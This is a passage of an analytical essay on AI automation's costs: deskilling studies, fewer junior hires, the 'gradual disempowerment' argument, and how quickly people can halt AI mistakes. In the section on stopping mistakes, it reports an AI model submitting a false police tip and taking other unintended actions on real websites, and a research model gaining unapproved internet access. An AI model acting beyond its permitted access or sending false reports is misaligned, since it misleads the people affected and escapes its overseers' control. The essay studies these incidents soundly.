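| YouTube | Videos removed | Clearing innocent videos | About 6 months |
| Klarna | Chats handled, money saved | Solving unusual problems | About 15 months |
| Michigan | Fraud findings | Finding out why records didn't match | 22 months |
| Australia | Differences in income records | Asking employers when people had worked | 38 months |

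The explanation is useful, but it would fit almost any failure, because people can always say afterwards that nobody had counted whatever went wrong. It also makes some of these organisations sound more innocent than they were. YouTube knew that its reviewers cleared innocent videos and predicted what would happen without them. Lawyers had warned Australian officials before the scheme began.

The last column suggests that how quickly an organisation reverses course also depends on who suffers when the uncounted work stops. Commonwealth Bank had to pay for overtime itself, and Klarna's unhappy customers could shop elsewhere. Claimants in Michigan and Australia couldn't switch to another government, and the debts wrongly charged to them looked like savings in the budget. The two governments took longest to reverse course, as one would expect if organisations react slowly to harm that falls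 on other people. But there are only five cases, and governments may just be slower than companies to change anything.

Better AI would prevent some of these failures. Klarna launched its chatbot early in 2024, and a model from late 2026 could probably solve many of the unusual problems that the chatbot couldn't. Siemiatkowski seems to expect this, since he plans to have a third fewer employees by 2030. But a better model wouldn't have helped the Australian student if nobody let it get the dates she had worked from her employer. It also wouldn't have corrected Commonwealth Bank's estimate of how many people the bank needed.

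The bank could have checked that estimate cheaply by telling the 45 workers to stop taking calls for a few weeks, while it still employed them, and seeing whether the queue grew.

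## Skills, consent and the ability to change course

Commonwealth Bank could have run that test only while it still employed people who knew how to answer the phones. An organisation that keeps skilled staff it rarely needs looks less productive than one that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong. People may also want a say in a change, however well it turns out, and output figures don't measure whether they had one or the value of keeping skilled staff in reserve.

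### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by how often they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

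The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experts, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which Margondai and colleagues think is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

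The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so something else had probably changed too, such as the patients or the pace of work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors working without AI may already have come to rely on it.

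A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

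| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The trial found no evidence that these doctors learned from it or lost skill. But they gained about a year and a half of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

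Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Three months of using AI for just over half of their examinations is unlikely to have made doctors with decades of practice forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have paid less attention because they were used to having help. Pedersen and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect is temporary. A Japanese study also found that doctors kept up their detection rates without AI over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls this finding reassuring, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years.

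### Getting the answer without the practice

People who are still learning have more to lose, since they might never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn a new programming library, with or without AI, and then take a quiz. According to Anthropic, where the research was done, those who used AI scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the task. The biggest gap was on debugging, or working out why code is wrong, which is the skill people most need when they check an AI's code.

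The effect can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, then took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, against 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, and AI could help people who were weak at fractions get past this screening. When they instead tested everyone before AI was available, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

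People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so some of the remaining gap probably reflects motivation. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and may not have felt like working once they lost the AI's help. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be keener to learn.

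AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those given access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the group. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites customer-support agents who kept some of their productivity gains from AI when the system went down. So a firm that wants its juniors to learn could have them write the first answer themselves and use AI for explanations, though this would give up some of the speed.

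### Today's juniors and tomorrow's checkers

Juniors can learn only if somebody hires them. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that automating junior work removes the training that produces experts, and there is some evidence that this has begun.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for changes that affected a whole firm equally, but technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and may have corrected this mainly by hiring fewer juniors.

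In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in AI-exposed occupations to official records. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found almost no change in pay or hours. That is good evidence about people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people looking for their first one.

The evidence was still unclear in early 2026. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But they found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so all of these figures may understate the present effect. However, some firms have moved to increase entry-level hiring, including IBM, which announced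 that it would triple its own.

A shortage of checkers would take years to appear. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 experienced checkers, 50 retire each year, training takes eight years, and half of all juniors finish it. Employers have to hire 100 juniors a year to replace those who retire. If they cut this to 50, the number of checkers stays the same for eight years because people already in training still qualify. Then it falls by 25 a year, and hiring more juniors at that point won't help for another eight years.

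A single firm has little reason to train people to check AI's work, since a rival can hire them. The whole profession might therefore cut back on training, even if every employer in it would be better off with more checkers later.

### Does a lost skill matter?

The obvious reply is that nobody may need those checkers in eight years. Few people regret being unable to shoe a horse, and writing proved useful despite Plato's worry that it would weaken memory. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

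The reply holds for a machine that is nearly always available and nearly always right. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and its AI is unavailable for 100 of them. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, and doctors' rate without it falls 6 points below what it used to be, the hospital finds adenomas in about 790 more patients when the AI is working and misses them in 6 more when it isn't. The loss of skill would outweigh the gain only if doctors worked without AI more than 57% of the time.

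That calculation depends on AI raising detection. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more growths with it than without it, so for doctors like them, no gain in detection would offset any loss of skill. Hospitals might do better to give the AI to trainees.

The calculation also leaves out checking. People rarely have to check a calculator's answer, but a doctor or programmer who supervises AI has to check its work all the time. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at following what is happening, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills a pilot needs when the automation fails. They would matter much less if software could check itself as reliably as Lean checks a proof, so the reply is stronger in mathematics than in medicine.

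Society could treat the training of juniors as insurance. Even a skill that people are unlikely to need is worth keeping if the chance of needing it justifies the resources required. Those resources are quite modest if a few thousand people maintain the skill, and much greater if every office has to slow down so that its staff can practise.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about power in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. Governments rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies rely on workers and customers. This gives people influence even between elections, since workers can strike and officials can refuse an unlawful order.

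If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will then have less reason to care what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, for example, may try harder to please them than to please voters. The companies may then get laws passed that let them replace more people, while AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters think. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would eventually lose so much influence that they could not regain it. This could happen even if each AI did roughly what its owner asked.

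David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, argues in an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and more productive economies. He says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." His argument adds a mechanism to Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power and helps explain why states that live off oil have often treated their people badly.

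But rich democracies also spend a great deal on people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Votes, courts and sympathy evidently help protect them. These protections developed in countries that usually needed most of their citizens, though, so nobody knows how well they would hold up if that changed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without resisting, and that the feedback loops in their account only make things worse. In practice, people who feel threatened organise, vote and strike, and some countries will move much more slowly than others. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives. This is a good objection to the claim that the slide would be smooth, but it offers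 less reassurance about where the slide would end. Strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so resistance would have to come early.

Other critics doubt that powerful people would give up control by accident. A company's shareholders could ask a trustworthy AI whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so. Defenders of the argument reply that competition may push people to give up control even when they would prefer to keep it. A company that waits a day for its directors to approve each plan may lose to a rival whose AI decides in seconds.

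The critics are probably right that some people would keep control for a long time if AI systems did what their owners wanted. That would do little to reassure everyone else, because losing influence to a few shareholders is not much better than losing it to a machine. The argument therefore depends less on AI escaping control than on who owns it.

None of this is a reason to keep a person in every loop. Automating payroll checks, for example, takes almost no power away from anyone. The worry is about the combined effect of millions of such changes, particularly in jobs whose holders can refuse to go along with something wrong.

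### How quickly can people stop a mistake?

A 2026 incident shows how long human correction can take. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, also covers other unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

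OpenAI reacted faster to a different problem. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

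Noticing a problem can take far longer than stopping it. An agent that acts once a minute can act at most once in 35 seconds, but about 88,000 times in two months. A faster switch wouldn't have helped in Philadelphia, because for most of that time nobody knew there was anything to stop. Money spent on finding mistakes sooner may therefore do more good than money spent on stopping them faster.

The pause took 11 days, or 3% of a year. A pause at one company doesn't delay the whole field by the same amount, and it may save time if it makes a serious accident less likely. Someone who expects AI to prevent most deaths could still object that the delay is very harmful. If the whole field reached that point 11 days later, there would be about 1.9 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day. The objection would be much stronger against a pause of several years.

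OpenAI could also stop fairly easily because few people outside the company were relying on its unfinished models. If a state switched off its benefits software for 11 days, claimants would go without money unless caseworkers could take over. The more an organisation automates, the more a halt disrupts its work, and the more tempted it will be to leave faulty software running. Staff who can still do the work by hand make it possible to stop, even if they rarely need to do it.

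### Who agreed to this pace?

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC reports that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Margondai and colleagues, half of US adults said the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

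Public unease doesn't prove that a change is bad. Nobody held a vote on electricity, and most people now consider it progress. People usually consent to a new technology by choosing to buy or use it, and many now do so with AI: 31% of US adults told Pew that they interact with it several times a day. This kind of consent works for a chatbot, which people can decline to use, but a claimant can't opt out of the state's fraud software, and a graduate can't avoid a job market with fewer junior posts.

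Whether the lack of consent counts against such a change depends on what progress means. If progress means only health, wealth and knowledge, a lack of consent matters when it makes things worse, for example by provoking the kind of conflict Jedlička expects. If progress includes self-government, a change that most people would have rejected is worth less even when it makes them richer. It could still be worth having, just as a good law can be even if a government passed it without consulting anyone.

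On the other side, patients have the strongest claim to faster adoption. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. It also describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. AI support cut the reading work by 44%, and the rate of cancers found between screenings did not rise. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died, but a woman whose cancer the old system would have missed has good reason to want the new one soon.

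People in poorer countries may also have more to gain, because many of them have no access to a specialist whom AI could replace. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. But excitement about AI in general isn't consent to any particular system. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no eligible study of doctors using AI in Latin America, where hospitals usually import such tools without testing them locally.

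If an American majority slowed AI down, it would be deciding for patients in Bangladesh who have no vote. American companies that speed AI up are also deciding for those patients, and for everyone else. The demand for consent therefore counts against imposing either a delay or a change, and a poll of one country can't settle which is worse.

Whether to use AI for a particular task is a separate question from how fast AI should develop. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still want it to read their mammogram next week. A dying patient who takes an untested drug risks mainly their own life, and can consent to that. A company that trains a more powerful model to find the drug sooner may put other people at risk too, and the patient can't consent on their behalf.
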